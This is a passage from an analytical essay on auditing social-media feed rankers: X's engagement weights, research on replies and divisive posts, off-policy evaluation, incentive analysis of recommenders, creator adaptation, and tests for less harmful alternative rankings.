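| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 13.5 | 20 |
| Quote | none | 5 |

A mutual follow is an account that the viewer follows and that follows the viewer back. For posts from all other accounts, the value of a predicted reply fell from 27 likes to 10. X therefore no longer uses the formula that was in place when researchers ran most of the audits of Twitter and X.

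### From a weight to its effect

JOPR explains that the weights in the 2026 file multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who already have. The largest weights attracted the most attention. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20 and reporting a post has a weight of −234, which led people to conclude wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights also partly reflect how rare an action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

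To find out which action lifts divisive posts, an auditor needs the weights and the predictions together. The lead of a divisive post over a calm one is

lead = Σ weight × (predicted probability for the divisive post − predicted probability for the calm post)

and each term in the sum shows what one action contributes. The weights below are X's from August 2026, but the probabilities are invented.

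| Action | Weight | Calm post | Divisive post | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 4% | −0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 1% | +0.0300 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.10% | 0.08% | −0.0040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.003% | −0.0047 |
| Total | | | | +0.0113 |

The divisive post leads here only because of replies, and it would lose its lead if the reply weight fell below about 3.1. But if only 0.5% of viewers actually reply to it, the predictor is at fault instead, because correcting that figure would put the calm post ahead at the existing weight. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by comparing predicted replies with actual ones, separately for divisive and calm posts.

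None of this is possible from the code alone. X's predictions depend on each viewer's history, which X can't publish, so an outsider who runs the ranker still can't reproduce what it predicted for real people. Narayanan thinks data matter much more than code, since two algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two datasets.

### Replies and users' values

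Auditors without access to the predictions can compare the posts a ranker promotes with the posts that get each kind of engagement. If the promoted posts resemble the posts people reply to more than the posts they like, replies are the part of the objective most likely to be responsible. Epstein and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why the values that X amplified tended not to match users' own.

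The comparison covered only posts from accounts that users followed, so X's choice of posts from other accounts can't explain the mismatch. X promoted posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts expressing caring or concern for nature. A preregistered replication found a correlation of −0.199 for Democrats, close to the main study's −0.229. For Republicans, it found +0.037, compared with −0.041 in the main study. The replication therefore seems to support the difference between the parties, but not the claim that X works against Republicans' values.

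Users mostly failed to notice the mismatch between their values and what the feed promoted. Their impressions of what it promoted correlated slightly positively with their values, at +0.031 for Democrats and +0.162 for Republicans, so an auditor who had only asked people about their feeds would have missed the mismatch.

The weight on replies is suspect because replies were the only kind of engagement that didn't match users' values, and the 2023 formula gave them 27 times the weight of likes. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement. If all other engagement had been likes, replies would still have supplied about two-thirds of the total weight under that formula (6.8 × 13.5 = 92, against 93.2 × 0.5 = 47). Under the August 2026 weights, their share would be about 42%. This calculation leaves out reposts, clicks and everything else X predicts, but it shows how a rare action can supply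 most of the weight in a score.

The correlations don't fit this explanation perfectly. Replies were close to neutral in both parties, and likes and reposts matched users' values. A ranker that mixed these signals should have produced more agreeable feeds than people got, so other causes probably contributed. The estimate for replies is also very imprecise because it rests on only about 65 replies (6.8% of the 961 recorded actions).

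One possible cause is other users' engagement. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', and a ranker that learned from overall popularity would bring that tilt into everyone's feed. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing posts, or that Democrats might argue more with posts they dislike, and he declined to choose between these explanations. The paper describes its findings as consistent with a loop in which angry replies bring more of the same, and leaves the causal test to future work.

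### What X changed

Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, responded to the study on 18 August, writing that its finding was no longer true. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he named the reply predictor as the largest contributor to ragebait and said the company had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content." He wrote that X had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

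Bier had access to data that outside auditors lack, so his account of the cause is important evidence, but it is less clear which part of the system he was blaming. A predictor that correctly forecasts angry replies is working as intended, and X changed the weight on its forecasts. The "15x" figure also doesn't match the published code. JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by mutual follows, which makes the weight four times as large.

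The change can reduce ragebait without lowering any angry post's score. For example, a stranger's jibe might have a 2% chance of getting a reply, and a friend's post a 1% chance. If we count only replies and apply X's 0.75 multiplier for strangers, the jibe scores 0.02 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.075. The friend's post used to score 0.05 and now scores 0.20, which moves it ahead of the jibe. But the change also raises the score of a friend's post that starts a quarrel.

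X has published no figures to support the tenfold reduction. Bier gave a different reason for the change when he announced it on 13 July. He said that data about mutual follows had been missing from the algorithm and that the replies under people's posts felt like a battleground with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports one user's count, in which accounts the user followed supplied 37% of the first 300 posts after the change, up from 27%. That suggests friends became more visible, but the count didn't measure anger. Researchers who were already recording feeds in June and July could check Bier's claim by comparing the two months, as long as they accounted for changes in the news.

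### Re-ranking logged data

A platform can test its own objective without showing anyone a new feed. If it has stored each candidate post with its predicted probabilities, it can change one weight, recompute the scores, sort the posts again and count the divisive ones near the top, across millions of feeds. The log has to include candidates that users never saw, because re-ranking only the posts they did see would give the same posts in a different order.

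According to JOPR, X's current model scores each candidate independently of the others. This makes such a test easier, because the auditor can change a weight without generating new predictions. The auditor would still have to rerun the adjustments made after the weighted sum, such as the penalty for repeated authors, because they depend on the rest of the list.

Re-ranking shows which posts would appear but not how people would respond to them. Whether viewers would hide the new posts, report them or regret reading them depends on reactions the log may not contain. Off-policy evaluation estimates such outcomes for a new ranking from data collected under an old one. The basic method, inverse propensity scoring, counts each recorded response more heavily if the new ranking would show the post more often, and less heavily if it would show it less often:

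estimate = (1/n) × Σ response × (probability of showing the post under the new ranking / probability under the old ranking)

Suppose a log covers 1,000 visits, and on each visit the old ranking put a jibe in the top slot with probability 0.2 and a calm post there with probability 0.8. A new ranking would change these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. Each recorded response to the jibe then gets a weight of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

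| Post in the top slot | Times shown | Viewers who hid it | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe | 200 | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Calm post | 800 | 8 | 1.1875 | 9.5 |

Viewers hid the top post in 28 of 1,000 visits, or 2.8%. The estimate for the new ranking, made without showing that ranking to anyone, is (5 + 9.5)/1,000 = 1.45%.

The method fails when the old ranking never showed a post that the new one would. Suppose the new ranking gives 30% of top slots to a conspiracy theory, 5% to the jibe and 65% to the calm post. The old probability for the conspiracy theory is zero, so the log contains no responses to it and the formula would have to divide by zero. In practice the post drops out of the sum and the estimate becomes 1.15%, which looks like an improvement on the other version. If viewers would hide the conspiracy theory 20% of the time, the true figure is 7.15%. The weights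 should average about 1 over the log, so their average of 0.7 here is one warning sign. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help.

Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. A post that the old ranking showed once in 1,000 visits and the new one would show in half of them gets a weight of 500, so the whole estimate could depend on one person's reaction. The problem is worse for whole feeds because the slots' weights multiply. If each of ten slots has a weight of 2, the feed has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Researchers can avoid this by treating each slot separately, but then they have to assume that a reader's reaction to the tenth angry post doesn't depend on the other nine.

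Most feeds also provide little usable data for this method because they sort posts by score. For any given viewer and moment, a post's chance of appearing in a particular place is then close to either 1 or 0. X's code includes an option to add some randomness when promoting posts that few people have seen, but it is off by default. To evaluate other objectives this way, a platform would have to shuffle some posts beforehand and record the probabilities. Even then, the estimate would describe readers and authors before they had adapted to the new ranking.

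### Is the formula itself at fault?

Outsiders without the logs can build a substitute, as Li and Gao did in September 2026 to study misinformation on X. They rebuilt the 2023 ranker, trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election, and changed only the rule that turns predictions into a score. They labeled tweets by the sources they link to rather than the claims they make, counting sites on a list of unreliable publishers as low-credibility and mainstream news outlets as high-credibility.

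They blame the weighted sum because it lets one-click likes and retweets substitute for replies and quotes, which require some thought. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility tweets, compared with 46.4% on high-credibility ones. A ranking rule that requires some predicted replies or quotes should therefore limit the reach of unreliable sources without having to identify them.

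The version that worked best multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1:

new score = old score × σ((score from replies and quotes − threshold) / scale)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold. Suppose two tweets each have an old score of 2, and replies and quotes contribute 1.5 of that score for the first tweet and 0.8 for the second. With a threshold of 1 and a scale of 0.5, their new scores are 1.46 and 0.80.

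In the simulation, this rule shifted exposure from low-credibility to high-credibility tweets by about 38 views per tweet. A typical tweet got about 101 views. Halving the reply weight shifted exposure slightly in the other direction. Li and Gao proved that any rule with fixed exchange rates between actions orders posts exactly as some weighted sum does, then tried 2,083 combinations of weights. About 74% of the combinations helped low-credibility tweets. Among all the combinations that kept the order of posts close to the existing one, the best achieved 24% of the new rule's effect. X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference.

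These data do not show that misinformation spreads faster, although the paper's title implies that it does. On X, the low-credibility tweets in the study's test sample averaged about a third as many views as the high-credibility ones. The paper's rule pushes these tweets even further behind, though the paper describes it as narrowing a gap. The simulation supports a narrower claim, that a sum gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than a rule requiring replies would.

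The simulated ranker is also cruder than X's. It uses information about the tweet and its author but not about the viewer. It predicts a nearly 50% chance of a like for the average labelled tweet, while people liked about 2% of the tweets they saw in the full collection. The result held in all 46 variations the researchers tried, but every variation used the same kind of simulation.

For an auditor concerned with divisive posts, the bigger problem is that the rule rewards replies. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues suspect that ranking by replies shows people more posts they object to, and Bier said X had seen this happen. A rule that promotes only posts likely to draw replies might therefore limit unreliable links but promote quarrels. Different parts of an objective may be responsible for different harms, and a part that increases misinformation could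 help reduce divisive posts, or vice versa.

### Changing only the instruction

Language models that curate feeds allow a cleaner experiment, because their objective is a written instruction that anyone can change. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, gave three models pools of 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each to pick the top ten. Each instruction either asked for one kind of post (interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or controversial) or just told the model to rank them. The models saw only the text, with no followers, likes, user histories or personalisation, so the supply of posts, candidate selection and readers' habits can't explain a difference in results between two instructions.

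The models were GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. With 100 trials for each combination of three models, three platforms and six instructions, the design gives 5,400 lists and 54,000 chosen posts. The paper's figure of 540,000 selections appears to count every post shown to the models.

A classifier gave each post a polarisation score from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher the chosen posts scored than the pool, and how each instruction compares with the neutral one.

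| Instruction | Compared with the pool | Compared with the neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | +0.231 | +0.023 |
| Neutral ("Rank these posts") | +0.208 | 0 |
| Engaging | +0.157 | −0.051 |
| Informative | +0.149 | −0.059 |

The models chose slightly more polarising posts when they weren't asked for engagement than when they were, so the preference came from the models or from something about the posts. An auditor who had tested only the instruction that asked for engagement would have found clear amplification and might have blamed the pursuit of engagement.

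Toxicity gave the opposite result. The models tolerated or preferred toxic posts when asked for engaging ones and avoided them when asked for informative ones. The posts came from the same pools, so the difference was due to the instruction.

The polarisation score may largely measure whether a post is about the news. Its average was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, where the share of posts about news and social issues was 45%, 78% and 82% respectively. All three models favoured news over posts about daily life, and that alone could make them appear to favour polarising posts. Comparing posts on the same topic would test this.

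The models also chose left-leaning authors more often than their share of the X pool would predict. Right-leaning authors outnumbered them there 43% to 18%. Pagan and colleagues gave the models no information about authors, so the models must have responded to features of the text that correlate with political leaning.

These results apply most directly to tools that build a feed from a written request, such as Bluesky's recently launched Attie, which runs on Claude. X's ranker is based on Grok but doesn't take written requests. The equivalent experiment for X would be to freeze the candidate posts for many real feeds and change one weight at a time, which only X has the data to do.

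## How ranking objectives reward changes in users and creators

Changing one of a ranker's weights and rerunning it on a fixed set of posts shows what it would pick for users as they are now. Over months, the posts people see may change what they click on, and the attention posts get may change what authors write. Either change can raise engagement, so an engagement objective can reward a ranker for causing it. An audit that collects feeds at a single moment will miss these changes.

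### A causal diagram of a feed

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such rewards from a diagram of what affects what. In their feed example, a system chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible:

original opinions → platform's model of those opinions → posts shown → later opinions → clicks

Another arrow runs directly from the posts to clicks, and one more runs from original opinions to later ones. The decision is which posts to show, and a policy is a rule for making that decision from the available data.

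A variable has a response incentive if every policy that gets the most clicks responds to it, meaning that some change imposed on the variable would change which posts the policy shows. To check whether a diagram allows a response incentive, an auditor deletes the arrows into the decision from data that don't help predict the goal. If a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision, a response incentive is possible.

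The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, while gender affects neither. The best predictor ignores gender but uses the school, so its predictions depend on race even though race is not an input. Withholding the school data removes the incentive to respond to race.

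This leads to a theorem about counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision would have been the same if a trait such as a person's sex, and everything it affects, had been different. All optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a trait if and only if the trait has a response incentive. If it has none, at least one optimal policy is fair, though others may not be. On a feed, sex affects interests, and interests affect both viewing history and clicks. If viewing history helps to predict clicks because both depend on interests, every click-maximising ranker that uses it is counterfactually unfair with respect to sex. The theorem doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones, such as showing more pregnancy videos to women.

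A control incentive concerns what the ranker can gain by influencing a variable. Everitt and colleagues say that one exists for a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative choice of posts d,

E[clicks if X were as it would be under d | data] ≠ E[clicks | data]

Everything except X's response to d stays as the policy left it. Suppose X is a user's later opinions, and the best policy shows the user angry political posts, 14% of which they click. With the opinions that calm posts would have produced, the same user would click on 10% of those angry posts. The ranker therefore gains clicks by changing the user's opinions. A diagram allows a control incentive on X whenever a path runs from the decision through X to the goal, as one does here.

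The diagram can't show how strong the incentive is, or whether it favours making users angrier or calmer. The diagram is also reliable only if its arrows are correct.

The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts would come from the user as they were before any recommendations, instead of the clicks that actually follow. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions. The model has to predict the reaction to each post as if the user had seen only that post, because otherwise the predictions would include the effect of earlier posts. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect.

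### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a ranker can learn to change its users even if it scores each post by the immediate reaction to it and gets no credit for what the user does next month.

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it later receives. Suppose a ranker correctly predicts 90% of clicks by 50 partisans and 60% of clicks by 50 moderates, for an average of 75%. If half the moderates quit because they dislike the feed, the average rises to 80%, even though the ranker has not become better at predicting anyone's clicks.

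Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would find it given enough training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. To test whether a method reveals an incentive, they use a very simple game in which a learner's reward depends on its current and previous actions.

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
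|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating yields an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But a learner designed to maximize only the current reward should defect, and the basic learning method did.

The next experiments added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and multiplied, although no single copy was optimizing for future rewards. Q-learning, a different method, also failed by learning to cooperate in three of five runs, without any selection between copies.

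When a platform runs several versions of a ranker for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement, it favors versions that change users in ways that increase engagement. This can happen even if each version predicts only immediate reactions, so an auditor who reads only the scoring formula would miss the incentive.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and the mix of users change faster. Typically, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

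One possible fix is to rotate the copies between separate groups of users, so that none benefits from its own earlier effects. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. All these results come from simulations. They are good evidence that a new training method can reveal a hidden incentive, but they don't show how much real users change, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to change.

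### Estimating a shift before it happens

*Agent Incentives* examines whether a reward for changing users could exist. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) presents a method intended to measure the change before a platform deploys a ranker. The method learns from data how preferences develop, predicts how a new ranker would affect them, and compares the result with a "safe" shift. Reference points for a safe shift include the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations.

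Suppose a user initially wants politics in 20% of posts. After three months, the user would want it in 25% under random recommendations and 45% under the new ranker. The new ranker's shift is 25 points measured from the user's starting preference, or 20 points measured from the result under random recommendations. A platform could then subtract a penalty from the ranker's engagement score for each point of shift, so that a ranker with slightly less engagement and a much smaller shift would score higher.

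In the paper's simulations, rankers trained with a penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than rankers trained without one. The estimated shifts also put the rankers in the same order as the true shifts, which were known because the users were simulated.

Nobody can observe real people's true preferences, so the method has to assume how preferences turn into choices, and a platform can check only whether the method predicts behaviour correctly. Deciding which preference shifts count as safe is also a value judgment. If initial preferences are the standard, a ranker is penalised when someone becomes interested in politics because of a war.

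### What a higher weight on likes and shares rewards

Creators also respond to a ranker, but the incentive criteria above cover only one decision-maker making one decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal diagrams with several decision-makers as a basis for extending the criteria. Economists have instead modelled how readers' reactions determine which posts a popularity ranking rewards.

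*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models people looking for news about an uncertain fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial views and the positions of the news items both cluster around the truth. Each person clicks on one item and is more likely to pick one near the top of the list. Most people also prefer items from their own side. After clicking, a person may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, a highlight adds a further η, and the platform puts the most popular items first.

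The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version, the probability that a person is willing to highlight anything is

1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of the person's view from the centre in standard deviations. This gives 0% at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Even willing people highlight only items close to their own view.

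In the long run, clicks on items at position y are proportional to

(1 + η × highlights per click at y) × (how common items at y are)

Suppose three-quarters of items are moderate and get 0.1 highlights per click, while the rest are extreme and get 0.4.

| Weight on highlights (η) | Moderate items | Extreme items | Extreme share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 25% |
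| 10 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.50 | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.75 × 11 = 8.25 | 0.25 × 41 = 10.25 | 55% |

Germano and colleagues prove that a higher weight raises total engagement, widens the gap between what the two sides read, and moves what people read further from the truth. The proof approximates how popularity affects an item's average position, and their simulations support this approximation. When they raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the gap between the sides grew from 1.8 to 2.8 and the average distance from the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6.

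The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Most people are near the centre, so a higher weight ranks moderate items higher. In the simulation, the same two figures fell to 1.3 and 1.7. The same weight on shares could therefore be harmless for film reviews but harmful for politics. An auditor should check who uses the rewarded action for each topic before concluding that a weight is harmful.

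The finding on misinformation is weaker than the one on polarization, because the model places the truth near the centre of opinion. This means that the more extreme an item is, the more false it is in the model. The paper acknowledges that the results may change when the truth lies far from the centre.

The paper also proposes a tax on each highlight, to give platforms a reason to choose a lower weight. But every person in the model clicks exactly once, so the weight can raise engagement only through highlights. A tax smaller than the value of a highlight to the platform would leave the best weight unchanged, and a larger one would push it to zero. For a tax to reduce the weight gradually, as the paper describes, the weight would also have to affect the number of clicks.

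The paper's evidence from real users concerns Facebook's 2018 ranking update, which gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions. Surveys in Italy and the United States show that after the update, people who got political information online, particularly on Facebook, became more likely than others to report extreme positions. Their affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own political side than the other, also grew more than other people's. These results fit the model, but people who follow politics online may have reacted differently to the events of 2018, including an Italian general election. The same update also made Facebook's ranking more personalised, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of the higher weight.

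### Testing the loop with people

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a version of this model on paid US participants. Each list contained ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions. Participants clicked on one article, read it and said whether they would like it or share it on social media.

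In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. The results supported the model's assumptions about behaviour. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, and people preferred articles from their own side. People on the far left said they would like or share about 50% of what they read, and people on the far right 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. With η at 100, a click from someone who highlights half the time adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who highlights 35% of the time.

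In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' behaviour. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everybody. The others had a highlight weight of 100 and a separate ranking for left, centre and right, each based only on that group's behaviour. With the second kind of list, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrists' clicks didn't change significantly.

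The experiment changed the weight and the personalisation together, so it can't show which was responsible. Both mattered in the simulations that varied them separately, but personalisation usually had the larger effect. Germano and colleagues' model also predicts that personalisation increases polarisation, though not misinformation.

The evidence for individual topics is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because people using the same list influenced one another. Each topic had only three lists per system. Even if all three lists under one system had scored higher than all three under the other, the one-sided p-value would be 0.05. The researchers found significant results by analysing single clicks or blocks of 10 to 50 clicks rather than whole lists. The similar pattern across most topics is more convincing than any one of those tests.

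### When creators respond

In both models, the articles stay the same and only their positions change, so authors cannot react to the ranking. The models do show what authors could gain by writing more extreme items. In the example above with a weight of 10, an extreme item gets 2.5 times as many clicks as a moderate one. An internal Facebook document quoted by Germano and colleagues makes this reward explicit, explaining that creators could contribute to the company's new goal by "posting content that you might reshare for your friends to engage on".

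Suppose authors respond to the weight of 10 until half of all items are extreme. The table measures amplification relative to the share of items published.

| | Extreme share of items published | Extreme share of clicks | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before authors respond | 25% | 45% | +82% |
| After authors respond | 50% | 71% | +43% |

An auditor who tracked only amplification would report that the problem had nearly halved, although people were reading extreme items far more often. If the platform then set the weight to zero, extreme items would still get half the clicks until authors changed their habits again.

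In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November in the HKS Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have neglected how ranking changes what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" and uses the idea to interpret experiments with conflicting results. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X did shift some opinions. Both results are compatible with a large effect on supply, because the experiments compare users whose feeds draw on the same pool of posts.

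Direct evidence that creators adapt to ranking weights is limited. According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting on Facebook's internal documents, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had increased the proportion of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The supply argument predicts this kind of response, but the figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and the party had a reason to blame Facebook.

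*From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that users quickly learn to share attention-grabbing posts because these attract likes, even when the posts are inaccurate. In its studies, also rewarding accuracy reduced misinformation and maintained engagement. This supports the view that users learn from rewards what to post, but the rewards came from other users' reactions. A change in ranking weights affects them less visibly, through how many people see their posts, so they may take longer to notice the effect or may misread its cause.

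### Measuring both effects

To detect changes in users, a platform would have to keep a randomly chosen group on a fixed ranking for months while everyone else got the usual one. The auditor should show both groups the same test posts at intervals, because their feeds contain different posts and clicks in them wouldn't be comparable. If both groups click on 10% of the divisive test posts in January, and in July the usual-ranking group clicks on 13% and the fixed-ranking group on 11%, the usual ranking accounts for 2 points of the 3-point increase. The other point comes from something that affected everyone, such as the news.

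The auditor also has to keep track of people who leave. If moderates quit, as in the earlier example, the average click rate on divisive posts can rise even though nobody has changed. Surveying everyone who was there at the start, including those who quit, separates this effect from a change in preferences. The ranker can affect whom people follow, so the auditor should also record each user's follow list at every stage.

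To measure how creators respond to a ranking change, an auditor needs the change to reach most of each creator's audience. Holding out some users doesn't work, because a creator's readers are in both groups. If a platform gave replies less weight in ranking for 1% of users, creators would hardly notice and would keep writing for the other 99%. The platform could instead, for instance, introduce the new weight in some countries or languages months before others. The auditor could then compare how creators' posts change in the countries or languages with the new weight and in those still waiting for it.

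These comparisons require every post by a fixed panel of authors, from well before the change until well after it. Posts collected from feeds would be a biased sample because the ranker has already selected them. A fixed panel also shows whether the same people are writing angrier posts or angrier people have joined. These two cases would require different remedies.

When a platform changes a weight for everyone at once, an auditor can compare authors who had more to gain with those who had less. When X raised the value of replies between mutual follows in July 2026, authors with many mutual follows gained more than those with few. If those with many began to post more conversationally and those with few did not, the new weight would be a likely reason. The comparison should run for many months, since Germano and colleagues' survey data suggest that the effects of Facebook's change on users'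 political positions took time to appear.

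## Comparing the current ranking with less harmful ones

The last step of a lending audit is a search for a less discriminatory alternative. An auditor of a feed can adapt this step by looking for a ranking that serves the platform about as well and does less harm. Showing that the current ranking amplifies angry posts, or that the weight on replies is responsible, doesn't prove that such a ranking exists, because every available alternative might be worse. The auditor has to test other rankings, preferably with real users.

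### A rule for accepting an alternative

Let E be a measure of how well a ranking serves the platform, such as minutes of use per day, and H a measure of harm, such as the number of hostile posts a user sees. With 0 for the current ranking and 1 for the alternative, the alternative qualifies if

(E₀ − E₁)/E₀ ≤ t and (H₀ − H₁)/H₀ ≥ m

Here t is the tolerance, the largest share of engagement that the platform should have to give up, and m is the smallest reduction in harm that justifies a change. Suppose t is 2% and m is 20%. Suppose also that under the current ranking, people spend 40 minutes a day on the platform and 12 of every 100 posts they see are hostile.

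| Ranking | Minutes per day | Hostile posts per 100 | Engagement lost | Harm reduced | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 12 | | | |
| A | 39.5 | 9 | 1.25% | 25% | Yes |
| B | 38 | 3 | 5% | 75% | No |

Many people would prefer B, and an exchange rate like the one Gillis and colleagues took from consumer law would allow it. If every 1% of lost engagement had to reduce harm by at least 10%, both A and B would qualify. But someone would then have to choose the rate instead of the tolerance.

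The rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose an experiment on ranking A estimates the loss at 0.4 minutes, with a standard error of 0.3. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could be as high as 1 minute, or 2.5%. An auditor should therefore accept A only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the tolerance of 0.8 minutes. With four times as many users and the same estimated loss, the standard error would halve, the upper limit would drop to 0.7 minutes, and A would qualify.

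The platform shouldn't set the tolerance alone. It loses out when engagement falls, while other people bear much of the harm, so it has a reason to choose zero, as some lenders did. Auditors shouldn't set it either if they have already seen the results. A regulator or a court is better placed, provided that it fixes the figure before the test. The platform's own records can help in choosing that figure. A company that accepts a 1% drop in use when it adds more advertisements can't easily argue that the same drop is intolerable when the aim is to reduce harm.

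Minutes of use measure only part of a platform's purpose, because people can spend time on a feed they dislike. The regulator could set a second tolerance for users' own ratings of the feed, so that a ranking doesn't qualify if it makes the feed less hostile but also less useful.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The most readily available alternative is the chronological feed, which X already offers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared it with the ranked feed in an experiment on US users in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

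Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one for each group, comparing people who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
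| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

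Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 41% held negative views of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

If switching the algorithm off had undone its effect, the combined figure in the right-hand column would be about −0.12. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.02, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal of that size.

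The researchers think this happened because the algorithm changed whom people followed. They collected the first 100 posts from both feeds of several hundred participants. In the ranked feed, conservative posts were 20% more common, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This is direct evidence that past ranking shapes the baseline that most audits use, since people who leave the ranked feed keep the list of accounts it helped to build.

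People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated than the rest, which could also explain why they reacted differently. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control. The result for switching the algorithm on is also based on only about 1,200 people and seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

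Whether a conservative shift counts as harm depends on what the auditor set out to measure. A critic might object to any ranking that changes users' opinions without their knowledge, but the shift isn't evidence of greater hostility between parties. If the harm being measured is hostility, the chronological feed does not qualify as a less harmful ranking for people who already use the ranked feed, because seven weeks without the algorithm did not reduce their affective polarization.

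### What Meta's 2020 experiments can show

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Limiting reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political ads, each tested in other experiments, also had no detectable effect on these outcomes, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

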